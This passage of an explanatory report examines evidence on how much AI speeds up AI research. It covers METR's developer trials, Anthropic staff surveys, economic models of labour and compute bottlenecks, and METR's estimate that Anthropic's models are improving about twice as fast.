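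The slowdown finding is specific to the tools of early 2025. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what people believed and what happened may have persisted since then, and it is the main reason to distrust surveys. But it comes from only 16 people, none of whom were recruited for working on AI research, and METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with a field experiment for the same people and the same measure.

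### Why the second trial could not settle the question

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results in February and called them an unreliable guide to AI's effect. The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

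METR believed that AI was probably helping more than this, because the people and tasks it helped most were missing. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which they could not use AI.

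Leaving out a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. The time saving is 5% without the two long tasks and 66% with them. It would still be wrong to treat 66% as the true gain. If the programmer would never have spent 20 hours on either long task, they may be Cadillac tasks, and including them would overstate the gain.

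METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks programmers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, but that the lower pay probably contributed. Since both changed at once, the number of refusals is a poor measure of how much more useful AI had become.

Timing tasks also became harder as programmers began to use agents. Some told METR that they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, which left them unsure how much time to record. A programmer might start three agents at nine o'clock, move between them, and finish all three tasks at half past ten. By hand, each task would have taken an hour. Recording an hour and a half for each task makes the tasks appear to take 50% longer with AI, although the programmer did three hours' work in an hour and a half. Recording only the minutes of active attention avoids this error but requires people to track many short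 interruptions. It also leaves out the time lost in switching between tasks, unless that loss is included in the time recorded for the other work.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data to look for larger effects within the sample. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% for tasks on which programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. These differences are modest, but the data exclude tasks that programmers never submitted, and reanalysis can't correct for that.

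METR has also considered assigning each person to work either with or without AI on everything. This would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Another option is to give everyone the same fixed task, as METR later did when it compared two Claude models. This removes the choice of tasks, but the result applies only to that task and misses the part of AI's value that comes from people being free to choose other work.

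### What staff say about their own productivity

AI companies can also survey their own researchers. Anthropic has published several such surveys, some in *system cards*, its reports on how it tested a new model. The table compares them with a larger survey by METR (2026), whose 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students.

| Survey | Respondents | Quantity | Answers |
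|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Productivity gain | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 16 staff | Productivity uplift | Median 2 times, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 staff | Output compared with no AI | Median 4 times |
| METR, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of work | Medians of 1.4 to 2 times |
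| METR, same survey | The same people | Speed | Median 3 times |

The Anthropic rows do not form a reliable trend, since the groups differ and the question may have changed. The earliest survey also gives reason for caution, because 27% of the work Claude assisted would not have been done otherwise, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. Staff used Claude in 60% of their work, which suggests that about a sixth of all their work was new. That share could be much larger now that AI can do more. In the figures for Opus 4.6, quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), the highest answer was about six times the lowest.

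The figure of 4 for Mythos Preview has attracted the most attention. Anthropic reported it in the model's system card as a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very high answers, and wrote that it was consistent with the company's own experience. The card did not include the number of respondents or the survey question, although Anthropic published more about the survey with its next model, Opus 4.7. METR describes the survey as a poll on the messaging service Slack. The Decoder (2026) reports 130 respondents.

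Redwood Research objected that a fourfold "productivity uplift" could mean several things. It could mean a serial uplift of 4, which Redwood thought very unlikely. It could also mean a fourfold *current work acceleration*, Redwood's term for how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This is the uplift on new tasks, and it is surprisingly easy for it to reach 4. In METR's example, someone spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI does nothing for the other 90%, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without it. The uplift in value could still be close to 1 if the website hardly matters.

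In the first weeks of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it followed up only positive claims, so it may have missed contributions nobody noticed.

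### How much the wording matters

METR's survey tried to separate value from speed. To measure value, METR asked people how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many people with the same skills but no AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answer on speed was 3, well above the medians on value, as the theory of old and new tasks predicts. METR was surprised that the gap was not larger.

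Other comparisons suggest that respondents were giving a general impression more than doing the calculation. The question about months resembles serial uplift and the one about copies resembles parallel uplift. Answers about copies should therefore be higher, because several people lose time coordinating, but METR found no clear sign of this. Answers about the fraction of value should be the inverse of answers about months, yet the two differed noticeably. METR also looked closely at seven people who had given answers of 10 or more to at least two of the questions on value. It could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It thought agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one of the seven cases, and suspected that even in that case quantity had risen more than value.

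People's recollections are more consistent with each other. The median respondent put the uplift in value at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The 2025 figure agrees with the 24% time saving that the programmers in the first trial forecast at about that time, which is equivalent to a speedup of 1.3. But those programmers were slower with AI, so agreement between the two self-reports does not show that either is correct.

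The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have unusual views about AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the first trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious.

METR recommends that AI companies define value carefully and ask managers or staff who study productivity, not only the people doing the work. Redwood would prefer to ask employees who understand the different meanings of uplift, even if they are not a representative sample. Both proposals would reduce confusion about the question. But a manager may have little to go on except the amount of code a team merges, and then the survey would have the same problems as counting code.

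### METR's review of the February risk report

Anthropic also relied largely on a staff survey when it argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. In the survey, 16 staff did not think the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports that the model, which had been public for months, was automating any dangerous field of research.

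The survey's key question was whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so the answers were little help in establishing that a risk is very low. Staff also read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher level of risk in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage staff to understate what the model could do.

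Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but pointed out that questioning only the people who give worrying answers can bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question. In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting this missing answer as negative.

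METR aimed these criticisms mainly at the question about replacing a researcher, not the one about productivity. But it also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, citing the first trial, and that doubt applies to both questions. METR also argued that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers, for example by carrying out every experiment while people chose the direction. A survey about replacement could miss that acceleration entirely.

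When Anthropic asked 18 staff about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. This time Anthropic did not follow up with them, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers. Skipping the follow-up avoided the earlier bias but left unclear how respondents had understood the question.

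### What more data can fix

A larger sample reduces errors that vary randomly between people or tasks. If the 16 staff were a random sample of a large workforce, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run from about the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest. With 130 people, it would run from about the 54th answer to the 77th, a much narrower part of the range. In a trial, halving the width of the interval takes about four times as much data. An AI company with thousands of employees could collect that much.

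Surveying more people doesn't reduce errors that respondents share. If everyone counts Cadillac tasks at the full time they would take by hand, a survey of 10,000 people will precisely measure the wrong quantity. Better question wording can help with that, but it can do less about over-optimism, whose size nobody has measured since early 2025.

There is more than one way to correct new surveys with the error from the first trial. The programmers in that trial believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI and were really 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 4 by this factor gives 2.7, which is close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 from code output. The same error can also be expressed as a gap of 39 percentage points in the time saved. A fourfold speedup means 75% less time, and subtracting 39 points leaves 36%, a speedup of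 1.6, which is close to Redwood's guess of 1.55. The data cannot show which correction is right, or whether either still applies to people with another year's experience of AI.

Other errors arise because almost nobody in these companies works without AI any more. "The same person without AI" could mean a researcher who loses AI tomorrow, or one who never had it. Suppose a task took 8 hours by hand in 2021 and takes 4 hours with AI today. A researcher who is out of practice, and whose project contains code that only AI has read closely, might now need 12 hours without it. A trial that took AI away would then measure a speedup of 3 (12 hours against 4), while the speedup since 2021 is 2 (8 hours against 4). Both figures are correct, but only the second shows how much faster research has become. A larger trial would estimate the first more precisely but would not help estimate the second.

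Trials also become more expensive as AI improves. At $150 an hour, a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it costs $300 with AI and $3,000 without. METR has suggested a survey in which people name the payment they would accept for losing AI for a month, and some of them then actually lose it. In METR's own survey, where the question was hypothetical, the median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI. A real chance of losing AI would encourage more careful answers, but people would still be pricing a sudden loss in a workplace organised around AI.

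A company could instead compare each new model with the one before it, while people still remember how to work with the older one, and multiply the results. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer people would refuse to take part. But errors in the same direction would compound. If five comparisons were each 10% too high, the combined estimate would be 61% too high. The first comparison, between early AI and none, would still have to come from trials like the one in 2025, whose participants were open-source programmers, not AI researchers.

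## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

A company whose researchers work three times as fast improves its AI less than three times as fast. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and working three times as fast does not give them three times as much of it. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power each year, and faster researchers do not add to that power. Even a company that knew its uplift exactly would therefore have to estimate how much faster its AI was improving, and that depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

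### Allowing for larger training runs

Forecasters often measure AI progress by *effective compute*, which combines larger training runs with better methods. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* defines growth in effective compute as how much more compute the older model's methods would have needed to match the newer model. If the newer model used twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

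Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If training compute also triples each year, effective compute grows 30-fold. To progress twice as fast, a company has to fit two such years into one, a 900-fold increase. If training compute still only triples, research has to supply a 300-fold gain instead of a tenfold one. Research at its old speed would take about 2.5 years to do that, so it has to go about 2.5 times as fast. The required speedup would be 3.6 times if the yearly gain from research had been twofold, and 2.3 times if it had been 50-fold.

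Ryan Greenblatt assumes nearly the same proportions in Redwood Research's April post on Anthropic's uplift. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If *R* is research speed relative to research without AI, and *P* is the resulting acceleration of progress, then

P = (2/3)·R + 1/3

Doubling overall progress again requires research to go 2.5 times as fast.

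### Greenblatt's rule of thumb

To get from uplift to research speed, Greenblatt uses

R = U^0.55 · C^0.45

where *U* is the serial uplift and *C* is experiment compute relative to what the company would otherwise have had. The exponents add up to 1, so a company with researchers twice as fast and twice the experiment compute does research twice as fast. If only the researchers speed up, *C* stays at 1. An uplift of 2.83, Kwa's simplest estimate for Anthropic, then gives a research speed of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Working backwards, doubling research speed takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

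Kwa applies the figure of 3.5 to Anthropic's threshold of doubling the overall pace of progress, but this leaves out training compute. With Greenblatt's other formula included, an uplift of 2.83 makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of 5.3.

The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement. He also finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and the reverse. The table shows what these alternatives and the equal exponents used by some other analysts imply.

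| Exponent on labour | Uplift that doubles research speed | Uplift that doubles overall progress | Research speed at an uplift of 2.83 | Overall progress at an uplift of 2.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The exponent matters much more when we infer uplift from overall progress than when we do the reverse. At a known uplift of 2.83, the estimates of overall progress range from 1.2 to 1.7. But if we know only that AI has doubled overall progress, the uplift could be anything from 3.7 to 21.

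One way to choose an exponent is to imagine the slow AI company that Greenblatt and Lifland describe, where everyone works at half speed with the same compute. Research would be 19% slower with an exponent of 0.3, 32% slower with 0.55 and 38% slower with 0.7, and few people could say with confidence which of these is right. Another way is to use shares of the research budget, as in Hulten's theorem. If a company spent twice as much on experiment compute as on researchers, the exponent on labour would be one-third, and doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 16.

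Companies and forecasters have also used very different conversions. According to Greenblatt, an uplift of about 8 doubles overall progress in the model used by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Anthropic wrote in April that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which would be about 40, since its staff survey had put the uplift at 4. With Greenblatt's split between research and training, requiring an uplift of 40 corresponds to an exponent on labour of only 0.25. Greenblatt was very sceptical of a figure as high as 40 and asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it.

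### Cotra's chain of inference

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, reasoned in the opposite direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and asked how large an uplift would be needed to produce that speedup if AI were the cause.

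Cotra calls the efficiency gains from research *compute multipliers*. Since training compute also contributes to progress, these multipliers have to grow more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Under Cotra's assumptions they would have to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a range she widens to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so research speeds up by the square root of the uplift. A speedup of 2 to 3 times therefore corresponds to an uplift of 4 to 9 times.

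The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that progresses faster also uses up the easy improvements faster, so an uplift that doubled progress at the start will no longer be enough to double it months later. Cotra estimates the uplift needed by November at perhaps 10, and says it could be substantially higher or lower.

Economists have a standard equation for this effect. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it in a form equivalent to

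growth rate of A = θ · A^(φ − 1) · F^λ

Here *A* is the quality of a company's algorithms, *F* is its research effort (labour and compute combined), and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. As before, λ is below 1 when researchers' combined effort is less than the sum of their individual efforts.

The effect on uplift can be large. Suppose λ is 1 and research effort had to double every year to keep the old pace. AI then makes research 2.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of 6.25 with equal exponents. After four months, the company has made ten months of progress at the old pace, so it is six months ahead of schedule. To keep going at the new speed, it needs the effort it would otherwise have needed six months later, which is √2 times higher. If compute stays on its old path, labour has to supply all the extra effort,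 so the uplift has to reach 12.5 after four months and 50 after a year. The last step of Cotra's chain therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and on how long the acceleration has lasted.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra notes agrees well with her estimate. This is only weak support for the estimate, because the method could have fit many other answers. If research is 2 to 3 times as fast, Greenblatt's alternative exponents give an uplift of 2.7 to 4.8 at one extreme and 10 to 39 at the other, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

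Cotra's estimate also assumes that experiment compute has stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more compute. If research became 2.5 times as fast, Greenblatt's exponents would imply an uplift of 5.3 with experiment compute on its old trend, but only 3.0 with twice that much compute. Estimating uplift from the pace of progress therefore requires knowing how much compute researchers had, which companies rarely publish.

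In a related calculation, Kwa applies Greenblatt's rule to a future in which compute grows eightfold in two years and uplift reaches 3.52. The rule gives 8^0.45 × 2, or 5.1, which Kwa describes as research progress going 5.1 times as fast. But compute was growing before AI helped much, and Cotra argues that this growth went towards keeping the old pace as ideas became harder to find. The 5.1 is therefore better understood as a measure of effort, and progress would be less than 5.1 times as fast.

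### Whether faster progress can feed itself

Diminishing returns also determine whether automated research would keep accelerating. Epoch AI's newsletter defines the *returns to research* as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If efficiency quadruples, for example, the returns are 2. With returns above 1 and no other bottleneck, AI systems that did all the research could improve themselves faster and faster without new hardware.

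Forethought, a research organisation, found that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which implies returns above 1. Epoch AI considers the estimates very uncertain, with some above 1 and some below. Some rely on efficiency gains of threefold a year, and using Epoch's tenfold figure instead would raise the estimated returns. But some of the measured gains may come from larger training runs, which would lower the estimated returns to research itself.

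Scarce compute makes the condition harder to meet. When only labour grows, Whitfill and Wu's equations require the returns multiplied by the exponent on labour to exceed 1. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the returns would have to be above 1.8, and with an exponent of 0.3, above 3.3.

### Is there a ceiling on research speed?

Under Greenblatt's rule, enough labour can always make research faster, even with no more compute. Sceptics think that compute eventually imposes a hard limit. Tom Davidson examined their argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the formula that Kwa applied to coding and other work, which allows for such a limit:

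R = (0.5·C^ρ + 0.5·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*L* is the amount of research labour and *C* is compute, both relative to today. The elasticity of substitution between them is 1/(1 − ρ), which may differ from the elasticity between coding and other work. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the earlier rule with equal exponents. When ρ is negative and compute is fixed, even unlimited labour cannot raise research speed above 0.5^(1/ρ) times today's speed, which is 32 times at ρ = −0.2.

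The table treats an uplift of 4 as four times as much labour and holds compute fixed.

| ρ | Elasticity | Research speed at an uplift of 4 | Uplift that makes research 2.5 times as fast | Ceiling on research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 6.3 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.8 | 11 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | No uplift is enough | 2 |

At an uplift of 4, the choice of ρ makes little difference, so a company could observe its progress closely for some time without learning whether it was heading for a ceiling of 6, a ceiling of 32, or no ceiling. At larger uplifts the difference is very large, so the dispute over ρ matters most for forecasts of the effects of fully automated research. Forethought estimates that full automation would initially make software improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

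The sceptics take their values of ρ from other parts of the economy. A study of US manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100.

Davidson doubts that these values apply to AI research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of faster or cleverer ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson expects fast AI researchers to reorganise their work in days or weeks.

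Davidson also considers the ceilings implausibly low. After talking to AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, he judged a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This argument relies on people's intuitions about a situation far from anything they have seen.

Other researchers have the opposite intuition. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so abundant labour would not speed things up enormously.

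The two sides give similar probabilities despite their opposing arguments. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. Epoch AI's newsletter, which predicts strong compute bottlenecks, puts the chance of software progress that fast at about 15%.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' own behaviour. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, and are drawn from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of staff and compute that will produce the research they want. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, so how much compute companies added per employee shows how readily one can replace the other. If the relative price of compute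 halves and companies use twice as much of it per employee, the elasticity is 1.

The simplest version of this calculation gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning companies would use about six times as much compute per employee after such a fall in price. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes. With equal weights on the two inputs, an uplift of about 4.5 would make research 2.5 times as fast, and there would be no ceiling on the speed-up.

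But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and those runs have grown. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, faster researchers would not speed up progress without more of these large experiments.

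The results are opposite because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose even faster than wages. Companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on compute. If that spending is treated as buying compute, they were switching to the cheaper input, as one would expect if compute and staff were good substitutes. If it is treated as buying near-frontier experiments, they were spending more on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that staff could not replace it.

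The data are too weak to choose between these accounts. The staff counts do not separate researchers from sales or operations staff, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and similar sources. The largest gap is in the data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the data, even though the second version is supposed to measure how companies respond to changes in the price of those experiments. They acknowledge that their estimate of research compute could be badly wrong.

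The simpler version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the result, which should not have happened if this version described research correctly. Companies may also have spent their money less efficiently than both versions assume, especially when chips were hard to buy at any price.

### Objections from the growth of compute

Davidson argues from history that near-frontier experiments are not essential. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run considerably fewer of these experiments. If they were a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. He concludes that researchers can learn from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a company's compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs at a given level of capability,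 so a fixed stock of processors can run more of them.

Epoch AI's work on the sources of efficiency gains weakens this objection. It found that the gain from switching from older LSTM designs to transformers grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolated to the largest recent runs, the total efficiency gain exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Larger training runs could therefore have kept measured efficiency rising while new discoveries slowed. However, the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and capabilities also improved in a year when training compute grew little. Epoch AI thinks better data probably explains that improvement.

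The growth of compute also poses a problem for the view that the ceiling is low. Suppose companies had a hundredth of today's compute a few years ago, and that extra researchers would still have helped them considerably. If research needs labour and compute in nearly fixed proportions, the compute added since then should have left labour as the scarce input. Labour could then grow about 100-fold before compute became the limit. Someone who believes in a low ceiling can reply that the proportions have changed because experiments on today's models need far more compute. The answer then depends, again, on how large an experiment has to be.

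### Experiments that could narrow the range

Epoch AI suggests studying how software progress changes when researchers are short of compute. A company could do this by randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams. If halving a team's budget reduced its progress by 27%, compute's exponent would be 0.45, as Greenblatt assumes. A 19% loss would imply an exponent of 0.3, and a 38% loss would imply 0.7. The company would need a good measure of each team's progress and enough teams to tell these losses apart. Teams would also learn from one another's results, so the experiment would understate the harm of a company-wide shortage.

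Small public tasks allow cheaper tests. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR proposes comparing this with what AI agents achieve for the same money, including the cost of both running the agents and the compute for their experiments. The budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents is the agents' *expenditure horizon*. Repeating the comparison with different mixes of labour and compute would give direct evidence on how well one replaces the other, at least on that task.

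However, results from small models may not hold for large ones. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Testing how often this happens requires training runs near the frontier, which few organisations can afford. Those that can may already have relevant records. According to Mowshowitz, METR's study of Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

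## Measuring acceleration at a whole company and attributing it to AI

An evaluator can measure how fast a company's models are improving without knowing the company's researcher uplift, its experiment compute or how quickly its researchers are running out of easy ideas. All three affect the rate of improvement, but outsiders know little about them. The evaluator compares the recent rate with the rate in an earlier period, then estimates how much of the difference would vanish if AI did none of the research. METR used this method to find that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Part of the evidence for the doubling is public, but most of the evidence about its cause is not.

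### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark can show a trend over several years, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later ones pass nearly all of an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks with a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability, *m*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *d*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

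score = 1/(1 + exp(−k·(m − d)))

where *k* determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores together. Two models that never took the same test can then have comparable abilities, as long as other models took both tests.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one has a difficulty of 150, with *k* at 0.1 for both. A model with an ability of 140 scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, and a model with an ability of 150 scores 88% and 50%. The same ten-point gain in ability raises the easy benchmark's score by 15 percentage points and the hard one's by 23.

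To measure acceleration, an analyst plots the models' abilities against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. With *t* counted in years from that date, the lines are

ability = m₀ + s₁·t before the date, and m₀ + s₂·t after it

The acceleration of progress is s₂/s₁, where s₁ is the rate of progress before a chosen date and s₂ is the rate after it. If ability rose by 15 points a year before the date and 29 points a year after it, progress accelerated 1.9-fold. An analyst who picks the date because a run of good results begins there will tend to overestimate the ratio.

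The ratio also depends on the scale. Test scores show which of two models is better, but measuring how much better requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. If each point gained after the date represented 60% as much real improvement as a point gained before it, the same scores would show an acceleration of 1.2.

Near the top of a benchmark, small differences in score affect estimated ability too much. In the example, a rise from 50% to 55% corresponds to 2 points of ability, and a rise from 90% to 95% to 7.5. A handful of faulty questions can therefore change a strong model's estimated ability considerably. This is a growing problem, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

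### The jump at Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes models it has not released. In April 2026, two months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview scored far above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the gain into METR's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. The gain equaled about 2.86 doublings, which would raise Opus 4.6's horizon from around 12 hours to 87 hours. That figure assumes that the relationship between the index and the time horizon holds far beyond the observed range.

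Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter on AI forecasting, asked the same question that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). In a discussion on his newsletter, the jump was estimated at about six months of progress in 2.2 months, based on figures that Anthropic published with Opus 4.7. This seemed to contradict some outsiders' estimate that Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch AI's original index. But one participant pointed out that both estimates used the same data points, all from Anthropic, so the outside estimate was not an independent check.

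A jump can also come from an increase in model size. Mythos Preview belonged to a new family of models, larger than Opus, and a company that starts training larger models may gain several months of progress once and then continue at its old pace. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the trend from before Mythos Preview, as one would expect if size explained the jump. This does not rule out faster research, because Opus 4.7 is a smaller model and its results do not measure how good the company's largest models have become.

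One description of the jump is six months of progress in 2.2 months, a gain of 3.8 months. Added to an ordinary year, that makes 15.8 months of progress in 12, or 1.3 times the old pace. The other description, eight months of progress in two, makes 18 months in 12, or 1.5 times the old pace. A line fitted to models spread evenly over the year would be slightly steeper, at about 1.4 times the old pace for the first description and 1.6 for the second. An analyst with data only up to the autumn of 2026 could therefore find a substantial acceleration even if the underlying pace had not changed. Telling a jump from a faster trend requires data on the models that came after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had not released all of them.

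### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR had access to the scores of those unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the arrangements. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff conducted the fifteen or so interviews and reviewed the internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free, mostly for analysing the data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

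METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It relied on Anthropic's scores and on the date when each model became available to most of the company's employees. These dates matter because a model can help with research for months before the public hears of it, and some models are never released.

The table gives the resulting estimates of how fast Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025.

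| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. More data of the same kind would therefore shrink the interval without settling which scale is right.

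METR gives two possible reasons why including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', in which case a comparison based on all developers' scores may understate Anthropic's recent progress.

The overall judgement also drew on interviews and internal measures. Most of the team, but not all, thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on *well-specified tasks*, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. News coverage sometimes dropped this condition. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the company as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Choosing a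 research direction is not a well-specified task, and progress on it could be slower or faster than the index suggests.

Anthropic's own tests show a small sign of such a difference. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. But *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, notes that Model 2 is less than two points from a public model of the same date on METR's graph of the AECI. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress.

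### A jump, a faster trend, or both

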